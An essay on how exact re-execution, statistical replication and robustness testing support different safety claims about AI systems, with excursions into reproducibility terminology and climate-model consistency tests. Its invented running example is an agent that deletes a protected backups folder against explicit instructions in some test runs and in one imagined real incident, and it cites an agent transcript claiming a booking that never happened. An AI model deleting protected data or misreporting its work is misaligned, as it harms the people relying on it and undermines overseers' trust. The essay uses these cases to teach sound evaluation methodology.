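# Which Kinds of Reproducibility Support Safety Claims About AI Systems

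## What can be repeated in an AI test, and the three kinds of safety claim

Reproducibility is the extent to which repeating the work gives the same result. In AI testing, the word covers several things that are easy to confuse. A computer may regenerate a model's output character for character. A model may misbehave about as often in a second batch of tests as it did in the first. Or the misbehaviour may persist after the tester has rewritten the instructions and swapped the tools. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers use such tests to support safety claims, which are statements about the harm an AI system did, could do or tends to do. A claim about a single incident needs a different kind of repetition from a claim about a model's general behaviour.

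### How a model produces a run

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

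Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that the tester or the provider sets. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87 percent, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 51 percent. A temperature of 0 is a special case in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. At any other temperature, it draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

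The draws come from a random-number generator whose output follows entirely from a starting number, the sampling seed. With the same seed and the same scores, the draws are the same. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text.

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that extracts commands from the model's text, runs them and feeds the results back, turn after turn. The environment is whatever the commands act on, such as a file system or a web browser. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and model together. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first prompt to last action. A transcript is the stored record of a run's prompts, reasoning,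 tool calls and tool outputs. The setting is everything around the model that a tester could change: prompt, tools, environment, and the budget of time or tokens.

A grader then decides how to classify the run. The grader may be a person, a short program or another language model, and it may examine the transcript or the state of the environment after the run. Which of these it examines can change the result. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's transcript ends with a statement that the flight is booked, but the airline's database may not contain a reservation.

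### Where chance enters

Training usually starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, and a training seed determines both. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, point out that minor variations between training runs can reverse the ranking of two competing models. When they re-examined a method for summarizing text, they found that its inventors had reported the best scores from ten training runs with unknown seeds. Most safety tests concern one finished set of weights, so variation between training runs doesn't affect them, but it does matter for claims about a training method. Someone who claims that a method makes models more honest has to train several models, because repeated tests of one model can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

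Sampling is the most familiar source of variation between runs. A fixed seed should remove it, but testers of commercial models cannot always set one. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) compared models at a time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered no seed and the online version of DeepSeek R1 ignored the temperature setting. The comparison therefore relies on statistical consistency across six runs per configuration.

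Even a fixed seed and a temperature of 0 do not guarantee identical text, because processors can round sums differently across machines or configurations. Providers also change the systems behind a hosted model without notice, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns. OpenAI supplies a fingerprint that can reveal such a change, but customers cannot restore the old configuration.

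An agent's environment also adds variation. A web page changes, a download fails, or a busy server slows a run until it hits its time limit. Because the agent adapts to what its tools return, these small differences can grow over later turns.

The last source is the grader. A language model used as a grader samples its verdicts like any other model, and human graders disagree with one another. Even a grader with no randomness can make a repetition give a different result if its scoring rule changes. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, froze one model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored them with three different rules for finding the final answer in the text. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent, while the least successful rule gave 54.59 percent. Choices made after grading can also change results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*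 (2026), an audit of its own ranking of eight model variants, lists several undocumented choices that could change a headline result even when the outputs stayed the same, including the time limit after which a slow model counted as unavailable. A second tester who does not know about such a choice will probably attribute the difference to the model.

### One test, repeated in three ways

In an invented test, an agent looks after a small company's file server. Its prompt tells it to free 50 gigabytes of disk space within ten minutes without deleting anything in a folder called "backups". The testers have filled the disk so that deleting the backups is by far the quickest way to free the space. After each run, a short program checks whether the folder is intact. The agent deletes backups in 12 of 200 runs, or 6 percent.

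*Exact re-execution* means running the same computation again and getting the same output, bit for bit. The testers pick one of the twelve bad runs, say run 83. They restore the server to its starting state, load the same weights, prompt and sampling seed on the same hardware and software, and start the agent again. If the attempt succeeds, the second transcript matches the first token for token, and the backups disappear at the same command. The testers can now stop the run at any point and examine it closely, but they have learned nothing new about the 6 percent.

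*Statistical replication* means drawing new runs under the same conditions and checking that the distribution or rate of outcomes agrees. The testers, or preferably a second team, draw another 200 runs with new sampling seeds, and the agent deletes backups in 9 of them, or 4.5 percent. The difference from the earlier 6 percent is well within what chance produces in samples of this size. The transcripts need not match the earlier ones, and probably none do. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that their field adopt this standard for all work with language models. They treat a single run as one draw from a distribution, and count a replication as successful when it recovers the distribution.

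*Robustness* means that a finding still holds when someone deliberately changes the prompt, tools, environment, grader or other conditions. The testers reword the prohibition, rename the folder "archive", replace the scaffold and have a person read the transcripts. Suppose the rate stays near 5 percent through all these changes but falls to zero when they remove the ten-minute deadline. The finding is then robust to wording and scaffold but depends on the deadline, and an honest report has to mention the deadline.

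Rerunning a test with a new sampling seed is statistical replication, because it draws again from the same distribution, whereas changing the temperature alters the distribution and so tests robustness. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), a study of extracting a model's factual knowledge, makes the same distinction. Its reproducibility test consists of 30 runs on three topics, with temperature 0 and no variable altered within a topic. Its robustness test takes one of the topics and varies the starting point (ten options), the prompt language (ten languages), the temperature (ten runs at 1.0), and the model (six models with two runs each).

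### Why the usual words are confusing

Plainer names for these activities would be "reproduction" and "replication", except that different fields have given the two words opposite meanings.

Accounts of reproducibility in computing usually begin with the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout. Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992), in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, described research reports on CD-ROM in which a button under a figure recalculated it from the original data and programs. To check a report, a reader deleted its reproducible figures, had the computer rebuild them, and saw whether they had come back. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert and that "a clerk can do it". They marked work that relied on proprietary software or unconventional hardware as nonreproducible. By that rule, most tests of hosted commercial models would also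 be marked nonreproducible. Later writers in this tradition added the term "replicating" for the harder job of writing new software from the published description and getting similar results.

In *Reproducible Research in Computational Science* (2011), the biostatistician Peng kept Claerbout's sense of reproducibility and ranked it below replication. He considers replication, in which independent investigators collect their own data, the ultimate standard. Reproducibility, in which others rerun the original code on the original data, is an attainable minimum for studies too large or too slow to do twice. Reproducing a result does not guarantee that it is correct.

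Laboratory scientists had long used the word differently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook in which one student makes five measurements in quick succession with the same glassware. The scatter among them is the method's repeatability. If five people make the measurement in five laboratories, the scatter is its reproducibility. The two are related by

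s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

where s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation, s_r the repeatability standard deviation, and s_L² the extra variance that comes from differences between laboratories. Reproducibility in this sense is the demanding test, and Claerbout's clerk could not judge it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, followed the measurement tradition in 2016 when it began to put badges on papers whose results others had checked. "Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the result with the original authors' own materials, and "reproduced" that the team had built everything anew.

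That put the ACM at odds with much of computational science. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found one group of researchers using "reproduce" for the minimum standard of same data and same methods, and another using "replicate" for it. In 2020 the ACM swapped its two definitions on the recommendation of the National Information Standards Organization. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) describes the change as "relatively minor". A "reproduced" badge from before mid-May 2020 means what a "replicated" badge has meant since, so readers have to check the version number on the badge to know which definition applies.

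*What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) tries to avoid the ambiguity of "reproducibility" by distinguishing three kinds. Methods reproducibility means reporting procedures and data fully enough for someone to repeat the procedures exactly. Results reproducibility means getting the same results from a new study that follows the old one as closely as possible. Inferential reproducibility means drawing the same conclusion from either a new study or a reanalysis of the old one. Plesser recommended these terms as a way to resolve the dispute over terminology. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead defines the existing terms. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Replicability means consistent results from studies that each collect their own data, and generalizability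 means that a result holds in other contexts or populations.

Not everyone uses the agreed definitions. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls the situation "kind of a mess" and acknowledges that some of the center's own "reproducibility projects" had collected new data. It proposes "repeatability" as the umbrella term for all such checks, although the chemistry textbook used that word for the narrowest of them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, writing in November 2026, use "replicability" when the data, code and model are all the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data, which is close to the reverse of the National Academies' usage.

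| Usage | Exact re-execution | Statistical replication | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Karrenbach | reproducibility | no term | replicability (a later addition) |
| Peng | reproducibility | replication | replication, if methods change too |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | reproducibility | replicability |
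| Goodman and colleagues | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility | inferential reproducibility, in part |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability | generalizability |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | replicability | replicability | robustness; reproducibility for new data |
| Verma | bitwise replay | statistical reproducibility | task-level reproducibility, in part |

The older definitions fit AI tests only roughly. They mostly concern who repeats the work and with whose materials, but for a language model it matters at least as much whether the repetition should give the same text or only the same rate, so the ACM's terms for a repetition with the same materials fill two columns. Commercial models fit the older categories even less well. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which tried to repeat published software-engineering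 studies, fits neither of the ACM's terms because the models had changed and the original materials were incomplete. Verma's levels fit best because they were designed for language models, but task-level reproducibility covers only one kind of robustness, namely whether scores stay within a set tolerance after a change in how the computer executes the model.

### Three kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ in their subject as much as repetitions do, and the file server can supply an example of each kind.

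Incident forensics is the reconstruction of a particular event in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. Suppose the agent has moved from testing to use at a real company, and one night the company's backups disappear. An investigator might claim that the agent issued the delete command after mistaking the folder for a duplicate, and that no intruder or faulty script was involved. This claim is about a single past run, and the evidence is whatever survives of that run, especially the transcript and the server's logs.

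A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Here the testers might give the model a copy of the server with a known security flaw and tell it to break in. They would then claim that the model can, or cannot, break into such a server without human help. The test doesn't show whether the model would try this unasked, because the testers told it to. They also use suitable prompts, good tools and enough time to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Without it, a capable model could look harmless.

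Alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave, and in particular whether it does what its developers and users intend when it could do otherwise. The disk-space test is an example. The agent is clearly able to delete a folder, and the testers want to know how often it does so against an explicit instruction, and under what pressure. They might claim that the agent breaks such prohibitions in about 6 percent of runs when it faces a deadline. This claim is about a rate, and it is usually meant to apply to more situations than the imaginary file server in the test.

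The same transcript can be used in more than one of these inquiries. Run 83 is enough to show that the agent can find and delete the backups, but it gives almost no idea of how often that happens. If the folder had belonged to a customer, an investigator would ask for the transcript of run 83 first.

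## Stating the claim and choosing what to repeat

"The agent is safe with backups" could mean that the agent did not cause last night's loss, that it rarely deletes backups, or that it never will. Each reading needs a different test. "The result reproduces" is just as vague, because it leaves out which result, under which conditions, and how close the agreement has to be. A tester has to make the logical form of such sentences explicit before choosing what to repeat.

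### Four forms of claim

Let X stand for the behaviour at issue, such as deleting the backups. Most safety claims then take one of four forms.

| Form | Example | Hold fixed | Vary | Rival explanation that the repetition removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single event: this run did X because of Y | The agent deleted the backups last night because a label marked them as duplicates | Weights, prompt, files and everything else up to the deletion | Nothing, to confirm the deletion; only Y, to test the cause | An intruder or a faulty script deleted the folder; the agent would have deleted it without Y |
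| Existence: the model can do X | The agent can break into this server without human help | Weights, task and test of success | Prompts, tools and budget until an attempt succeeds, then fresh copies of the task | The success came from a leaked answer, hidden help or a grading mistake |
| Rate: X in p percent of runs in setting S | The agent deletes the backups in 6 percent of runs of the disk-space test | Weights and the whole setting | Sampling seed | The figure is an accident of the runs drawn |
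| Absence: not X in any setting that matters | The agent leaves protected folders alone on any customer's server | Weights and the definition of X | Settings, as widely as the claim reaches, and sampling seeds | The testers looked in the wrong places or did not try hard enough |

A single-event claim covers what happened and why, and the two parts need different kinds of repetition. Exact re-execution can confirm that the agent issued the delete command, but it can't show why, because the suspected cause is present in every faithful rerun. To test the cause, investigators have to remove it, for example by correcting the label, and see what the agent does instead. One altered run is not enough, because the new text shifts the token probabilities and the run may take a different course for reasons unrelated to the label, even with the old sampling seed. Investigators therefore draw many continuations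 with the original label and many with the corrected one. If the agent deletes the folder in 80 percent of runs with the original label and 5 percent with the corrected one, the original label accounts for most of the risk, although the agent could still have deleted the folder without it.

One genuine success proves that a model can do X, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Rerunning a failed attempt with the same seed only produces the same failure, so it adds no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Rerunning a success is more useful, because the tester can watch it closely and make sure that nobody leaked the answer. Saying that a model "can" do something may also leave out how often it succeeds. A model that breaks into a server once in 1,000 attempts can do it, but a reader may imagine that it succeeds on the first try. Even at that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000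 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

Taken literally, the claim that a model never writes X is false for almost any X. The formula for token probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero, so at any temperature above 0 every possible text has some probability unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. A testable claim of absence therefore needs to give a maximum rate and list the settings it covers, for example that X occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000 in each listed setting. Testers should choose the rate and the settings according to how bad X would be, before they see any results.

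"The model is safe" usually combines several claims that a harm is absent, one for each harm the speaker has in mind. "The result reproduces" most often means that a second team did new runs in the same setting and found a rate that differed from the original by no more than a margin the team had chosen beforehand.

### One model or a training method

All four forms can describe either a released model or a method of training models. For a claim about one released model, the weights stay fixed and each repetition uses a new sampling seed. A claim about a method covers every model the method might produce, so the recipe stays fixed and each repetition uses a new training seed.

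Suppose testers train k models by the same method, run each one n times, and average the deletion rates. The variance of that average is

σ²/k + v/(kn)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates from one trained model to another, and v is the average variance of a single run's outcome, counting a deletion as 1 and anything else as 0. Increasing n shrinks only v/(kn). With a single model, σ² remains in full however many runs the testers draw.

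A developer might train one model with a new method meant to lower the deletion rate from 6 percent, run it 20,000 times and find a rate of 2 percent. Sampling error can't explain the 2 percent figure, so the claim about this model holds if the developer releases it. But suppose four more models, trained with new seeds, have rates of 1, 5, 8 and 9 percent. The average over all five is 5 percent, so the method may have done very little and the first model may have been lucky. The original 6 percent may also be unrepresentative if it came from a single model. Because training a large model several times is expensive, a developer may have to limit its claim to the one model.

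### What an identical repetition is worth

Researchers in machine learning and the philosophy of science disagree about how much repetition proves, especially exact repetition. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) objected to a growing demand that machine-learning researchers submit their full code so that others could regenerate their results. He considers regenerating results this way the weakest of all possible reproductions. He advises researchers to "replicate the result not the experiment" and holds that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first.

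His main example is the speed of light. In 1671 the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many of his contemporaries preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its interaction with its moons. Observing more eclipses of Io would have shown the same pattern without ruling out those explanations. James Bradley's discovery of shifts in the apparent positions of stars persuaded most scientists in 1729. A finite speed of light could also explain these shifts, which did not involve Jupiter's moons.

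Peng, writing two years after Drummond and without mentioning him, defends the rerun as a minimum standard for two practical reasons. Regulators, for example, may have to decide about a pollutant before anyone can repeat a long study of its health effects. The original code is also the best way to find the bug when a result looks wrong. His evidence that the standard works is thin. The journal *Biostatistics* offered to rerun its authors' code, and from July 2009 to July 2011 it marked five of its 125 articles as successfully rerun. None of the submitted analyses failed, but their authors had volunteered, so we can infer little about everyone else's code.

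Whether Drummond's ranking holds depends on the kind of claim. He assumes that scientists run a particular experiment only to establish a general idea. For claims about a rate or an absence he is largely right, since repeating one run perfectly adds no information about other runs. But a single-event claim is about one particular run, so a different experiment would be about something else. Drummond also thought that exact repetition would at best prevent fraud, which he considered too rare to justify the effort. That judgement is harder to accept when a company reports on the safety of its own product.

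A more radical position is that no ranking holds for all research. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, sorts research into six types by how far researchers control the conditions and how much they rely on statistics. Software developers control all the conditions and expect identical results from identical data. Clinical trialists expect similar patterns from repeated trials. Biologists who study laboratory organisms often repeat an experiment to find out what makes the result change. Archaeologists can't dig up the same find twice, so they rely on the expectation that any skilled colleague with the same material would reach similar results. Anthropologists who live among the people they study expect different observers to see different things.

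Leonelli's best argument is that a single standard can hide important variation. Researchers who want their results to repeat may write general protocols and leave out local details. Studies of mice rarely report food, bedding or light, although all three affect the animals' biology. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Leonelli quotes and disagrees with, argues that replication has many problems but must remain the aspiration of science because it is the fundamental way to show that results are secure.

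AI testing includes several of Leonelli's types. Replaying a stored run is like debugging software, a batch of 200 runs is like a trial, and an incident on a customer's server is as unrepeatable as an archaeological find. Applying one standard to all three would mean either rejecting sound incident reports or accepting weak claims about rates. Collins's worry still applies, because a developer who can choose among standards can pick the easiest. Stating the form of the claim before the test removes most of that freedom.

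### What a repetition may change

No two experiments are identical, so anyone who repeats one has to decide which differences matter. In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) offers a rule. An experiment has four components: the units under study (often people), the treatments they receive, the measurements and the setting. Each component is either fixed, meaning the claim covers only what the experimenter used, or random, meaning the experimenter drew a sample from a larger population. A replication draws new samples for the random components and keeps the fixed ones the same, to find out how reliable the original experiment was.

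Machery illustrates this with a psychology experiment in which 60 people solved probability problems. There were 15 problems, each in four formats, and people did much better when the numbers appeared as frequencies. Both the people and the problems were samples, so a second team could recruit new people, write new problems of the same sort, and still be replicating the experiment.

Under this rule, the claim about the file server determines whether rewording the prompt counts as statistical replication or as a test of robustness. If the claim is about one exact prompt, rewording it tests robustness, but if the claim is about "requests to free disk space", the tested prompt was one sample from many, and a proper replication has to draw others. Two hundred runs of a single prompt are then a sample of only one prompt, just as 20,000 runs of one model are a sample of only one model and give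 little evidence about a training method.

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery allows too few generalizations and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalizability. They add that he does not address a deeper dispute about values and how science should allocate its resources. The sampling objection matters for AI tests because nobody has a list of all requests to free disk space to sample from at random. Testers write prompts that seem typical and have to argue that real users would write similar ones. Machery's rule is still useful without random sampling because it requires testers to state which components the claim generalizes over.

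Repeating a test under the same conditions removes only chance errors, however carefully testers draw new samples. Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, argues that systematic errors are more important, as when an experimenter finds a real effect but attributes it to the wrong feature of the experiment. In 1993 three researchers reported that listening to a Mozart sonata improved spatial reasoning. Critics suggested that the music worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood, not because it was by Mozart. Others found no effect using different tests of spatial ability, and one of the original researchers conceded that the effect was limited to the kind of reasoning measured in the first study. Playing the same sonata to more people and giving them the same test could not have shown why the music worked or which kinds of reasoning it improved. Feest writes that direct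 replication can perhaps show that something exists, but not what it is.

The usual remedy is to test the same idea in a different way. Feest thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Two tests of "obedience to prohibitions" may agree even though both measure something else, or disagree because only one of them measures obedience. Feest would rather have researchers look directly for systematic errors than call this work replication.

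This argument has two answers. First, testers can write down in advance that the two tests should agree if both measure obedience. A disagreement then shows that something in their understanding was wrong, even if it doesn't show what, so they have not assumed their conclusion. Second, the search for systematic errors depends on plain repetition. A tester who removes the deadline and sees fewer deletions can attribute the drop to the deadline only if the rate was steady before the change. Feest's criticism still applies to reports that present a large number of runs as evidence for an interpretation. For example, twelve deletions in 200 runs show that the agent deletes the folder, but not that it does so "under time pressure".

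### When agreement between different tests counts

Testers can expose systematic errors by changing the conditions, but not every change helps. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives the classic account of why varied evidence is strong. The procedure is to analyse several independent ways of reaching a result, find what stays the same across them, determine how far that agreement extends, and explain where it fails. If each of m independent methods misleads with probability p₀, all of them mislead together with probability p₀ᵐ. Three independent tests that each mislead 20 percent of the time would all do so together in 0.8 percent of cases.

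The calculation assumes that the tests err independently. Suppose the three tests share a grader, and a faulty grader misleads all of them in 10 percent of cases. If each test still misleads 20 percent of the time overall and the remaining errors are independent, the probability that all three mislead rises from 0.8 percent to about 10 percent. Wimsatt calls the mistaken confidence caused by such hidden links "illusory robustness." Using different materials or assumptions in each test does not guarantee independence, as Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*.

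Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that scientists rarely have independent tests and manage well without them. His leading case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He first suspected that the pollen's unusual size and shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then considered causes specific to living matter, but powdered minerals also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. These experiments were far from independent. The pollen and mineral tests both used water and the same method of suspension, so a flaw in one would cast doubt on the other. They were valuable because each change ruled out a possible cause.

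On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when it can separate the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier tests left standing. Bayes's rule expresses the same point in numbers. For a favoured explanation H, a rival K and a new result R,

P(H|R) / P(K|R) = [P(R|H) / P(R|K)] × [P(H) / P(K)]

If H and K make the result equally likely, the fraction in square brackets is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds between them, even if it looks very different from earlier tests. If H makes the result ten times as likely as K does, the odds in favour of H rise tenfold.

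A result that disappears when the method changes can be equally informative. Early electron microscopists saw pouches in the membranes of bacteria and named them mesosomes. The pouches appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. If a model misbehaves with only one scaffold, there is similar reason to suspect that the scaffold created the misbehaviour.

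Schupbach's approach suits AI testing better than requiring full independence, because tests of a single model all share its weights and so can never be fully independent. But testers can eliminate only the rival explanations they have thought of. For example, Brown ruled out one cause after another, but did not reach the molecular explanation, which Einstein gave almost 80 years later.

### A claim worked through

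Suppose the developer of the file-server agent retrains it and announces, "We have fixed the problem. The agent no longer deletes backups, and the result reproduces." As evidence, the developer cites 100 runs of the new version in which the backups always survived. Each run started from the same server state, prompt and sampling seed as run 83, in which the old version had deleted the folder.

The announcement is a claim of absence, but the developer tested it by exact re-execution. This was a mistake, because all 100 transcripts are the same, token for token, and so count as only one run. The old version spared the backups in 94 percent of its runs, so one clean run would have been likely even if the retraining had done nothing. By Bayes's rule, that run raises the odds that the fix works by a factor of at most 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The developer also did not replay the original accident.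 The new weights give different scores, so the same random draws can select different tokens, and the seed of run 83 is no more likely than any other to make the new version fail.

A second team starts with the narrower claim that the new version deletes the backups less often in the disk-space test. The team keeps the weights and setting fixed, runs the test 200 times with new sampling seeds, and finds no deletions. If the deletion rate were still 6 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.94²⁰⁰, or about four in a million. Luck is no longer a plausible explanation, so the retraining has clearly changed something.

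Customers, though, want to know that the agent will leave alone any folder they tell it not to touch. The retraining may have taught the agent to avoid folders called "backups" without making it any more obedient. The developer offers ten further tests with other disk sizes, file types and deadlines, all without a deletion. The folder is called "backups" in all ten, so the tests can't distinguish greater obedience from avoidance of that name. The team then renames the folder "archive", keeps the prohibition, and runs the test another 200 times. The agent deletes the folder in 11 of those runs, or 5.5 percent, which is close to the old rate. The developer can still claim that this version does not delete a folder called "backups" in the disk-space test.

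## Deciding what counts as the same result

The second team in the file-server example treated 5.5 percent as close to the old rate of 6 percent, but never said how far apart two rates could be and still count as the same. Every repetition needs such a standard, and changing it can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data.

### Four standards of sameness

| Standard | Two results are the same if | Main cost | Main weakness |
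|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every stored number or character matches | Fixed hardware and software, often slower computing | Rejects harmless rounding differences; a bug repeats perfectly |
| Numerical tolerance | No number differs by more than a set amount | Someone has to justify the amount | Breaks down where tiny differences grow quickly |
| Indistinguishable distributions | Many runs of each reveal no difference in the overall pattern | Many runs | Misses whatever nobody measured, and differences too small for the number of runs |
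| Same conclusion | Both lead to the same decision | Agreement on the decision rule beforehand | Hides large changes on one side of a threshold and magnifies small ones across it |

Checking for identical bits requires no judgement, so Claerbout's clerk could do it. A tolerance suits numbers such as token scores, but not text, because "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" differ by only a few characters. The weakness of the loosest standard is that it ignores how far apart two results are. If a company refuses to release any agent with a deletion rate above 5 percent, rates of 0.1 and 4.9 percent count as the same result, but 4.9 and 5.1 percent do not.

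"The same conclusion" can also mean several things. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 scientists, published repetitions of 100 psychology experiments. Fabry and Fischer (2015), in *Replication*, report that 97 percent of the original studies had a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no effect. Only 36 percent of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* points out that significance was just one of at least five possible criteria for success. The success rate was 39 percent when the repeating teams judged for themselves, 47 percent when the original effect had to lie within the new study's margin of error, and 68 percent when the old and new data were pooled and the combined effect had to be significant. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility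 Project* adds that the original and new effect sizes had a correlation of 0.51, so experiments with larger original effects tended to show larger effects when repeated.

Each criterion has its own bias. Pooling carries over any exaggeration in the original study. Requiring significance penalizes a repetition with too few participants. The margin-of-error criterion favours such a repetition, because its wide margin easily includes the original effect.

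### How climate modellers replaced identical bits

Climate modellers have had to decide in practice what counts as the same result. A given version of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, produces bit-for-bit identical output on the same machine with the same number of processors. A new machine or a new compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how their last digits are rounded. Because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic, those differences soon produce different weather.

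Climate modellers used to check a new machine by simulating several hundred years on it, typically 400, and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the comparison. In 1997 Rosinski and Williamson proposed a tolerance instead, requiring that rounding differences grow no faster over the first few days than a tiny deliberate disturbance. This worked until a new version of the atmosphere model amplified small disturbances so strongly that differences exceeded the tolerance within a few time steps.

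*A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) presents a five-step test that uses distributions to decide whether results count as the same.

1. On a trusted machine, run the model 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differ only in random disturbances to the starting temperatures of about 10⁻¹⁴, which should not affect the climate but give every run its own weather. Together the runs form an ensemble.
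2. Average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the globe and the year. Subtract the ensemble's mean for that variable and divide by its standard deviation, so that all variables have the same scale.
3. Convert the variables into principal components, which are weighted combinations that do not correlate with one another. In symbols, S = PᵀV, where V holds the rescaled averages, P the weights and S the resulting scores. Without this step, one fault could count many times, because many of the variables rise and fall together.
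4. Run the changed model three times for a year and calculate its first 50 scores with the same weights. A score fails if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean.
5. Reject the changed model if at least three components each fail in two or more of the three runs.

The last rule keeps false alarms rare. A sound model's score on any one component falls outside the range about 5 percent of the time, so that component fails in at least two of three runs about 0.7 percent of the time. If the components vary independently, three or more of the 50 will fail this way in about 0.6 percent of tests. Baker and colleagues chose the rule by simulation to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. They kept 50 components, even though the first two account for 38 percent of the variation, because a bug may appear in a combination of variables that normally varies little.

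They then tested changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five harmless changes, such as a different compiler, all passed. Ten of eleven changes that climate scientists expected to alter the climate failed, with 9 to 45 components out of range. The eleventh changed horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small-scale motion and mostly affects extremes such as heavy rain. Those extremes barely show in a yearly global average, so the change passed.

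Other machines gave less clear results. Three of nine set-ups failed, with only four or five components out of range, and further runs on two of those machines gave both passes and failures. Later work found that one of them, Mira, passed once programmers disabled an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. Rounding once is usually more accurate than rounding twice, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the new machine is wrong. The test has also caught real errors, including faults in a new sea-ice component that its developers had not expected to change the climate.

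### A shorter test and a failure between machines

Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, shortened the simulated period from a year to about five hours, so each run needed about one-seventieth of the computing. They enlarged the ensemble to 350 runs and used the variables' values at the ninth step instead of yearly averages. The short and long tests agreed on most changes. To study the disagreements, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs of each changed model and applied the test to every set of three runs.

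Replacing the random-number generator in the radiation code failed 99.4 percent of the short tests but only 4.7 percent of the one-year tests. The change affects clouds at first but shouldn't affect the climate. A deliberate bug that stopped the Earth's surface north of 57 degrees from reflecting sunlight failed 41.6 percent of the one-year tests but only 0.1 percent of the short ones, because the simulation starts on 1 January, when the far north is almost dark. The diffusion change that had passed Baker's original test failed every short test. Each test can therefore catch changes that the other usually misses, and a developer who wants to know whether the climate has changed should give more weight to the long test. Developers now use both to find unwanted changes in CESM, and *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to another model,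 MPAS.

Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues (2020) found a more serious failure in a jointly developed European model, which they describe in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model*. Version 3.1 gave bit-for-bit identical results when they ran it twice on the same machine. They made five 20-year runs on a computer in Reading and five on one in Barcelona. For each of 13 variables, they calculated how far every run lay from reference data and compared the two sets of five distances. Four variables differed at the 5 percent significance level, and chance alone would produce less than one such difference on average. The difference was greatest around Antarctica, where the two machines produced clearly different amounts of winter sea ice.

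Massonnet and colleagues suspect a programming error in the code for river runoff. If the program never set the starting values of an array, each compiler would have filled in its own. Exact re-execution on one machine would then have repeated the error, and only the move to another machine exposed it.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Version 3.2 of EC-Earth showed no difference in any of the 13 variables. But with five runs on each machine, the statistical test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the two averages were at least two standard deviations apart, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Massonnet and colleagues recommend assuming that a climate model does not carry over to a new machine until someone proves that it does. Their own test is based on the opposite assumption, since a model passes unless the runs reveal a difference, and passing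 is easier with fewer runs.

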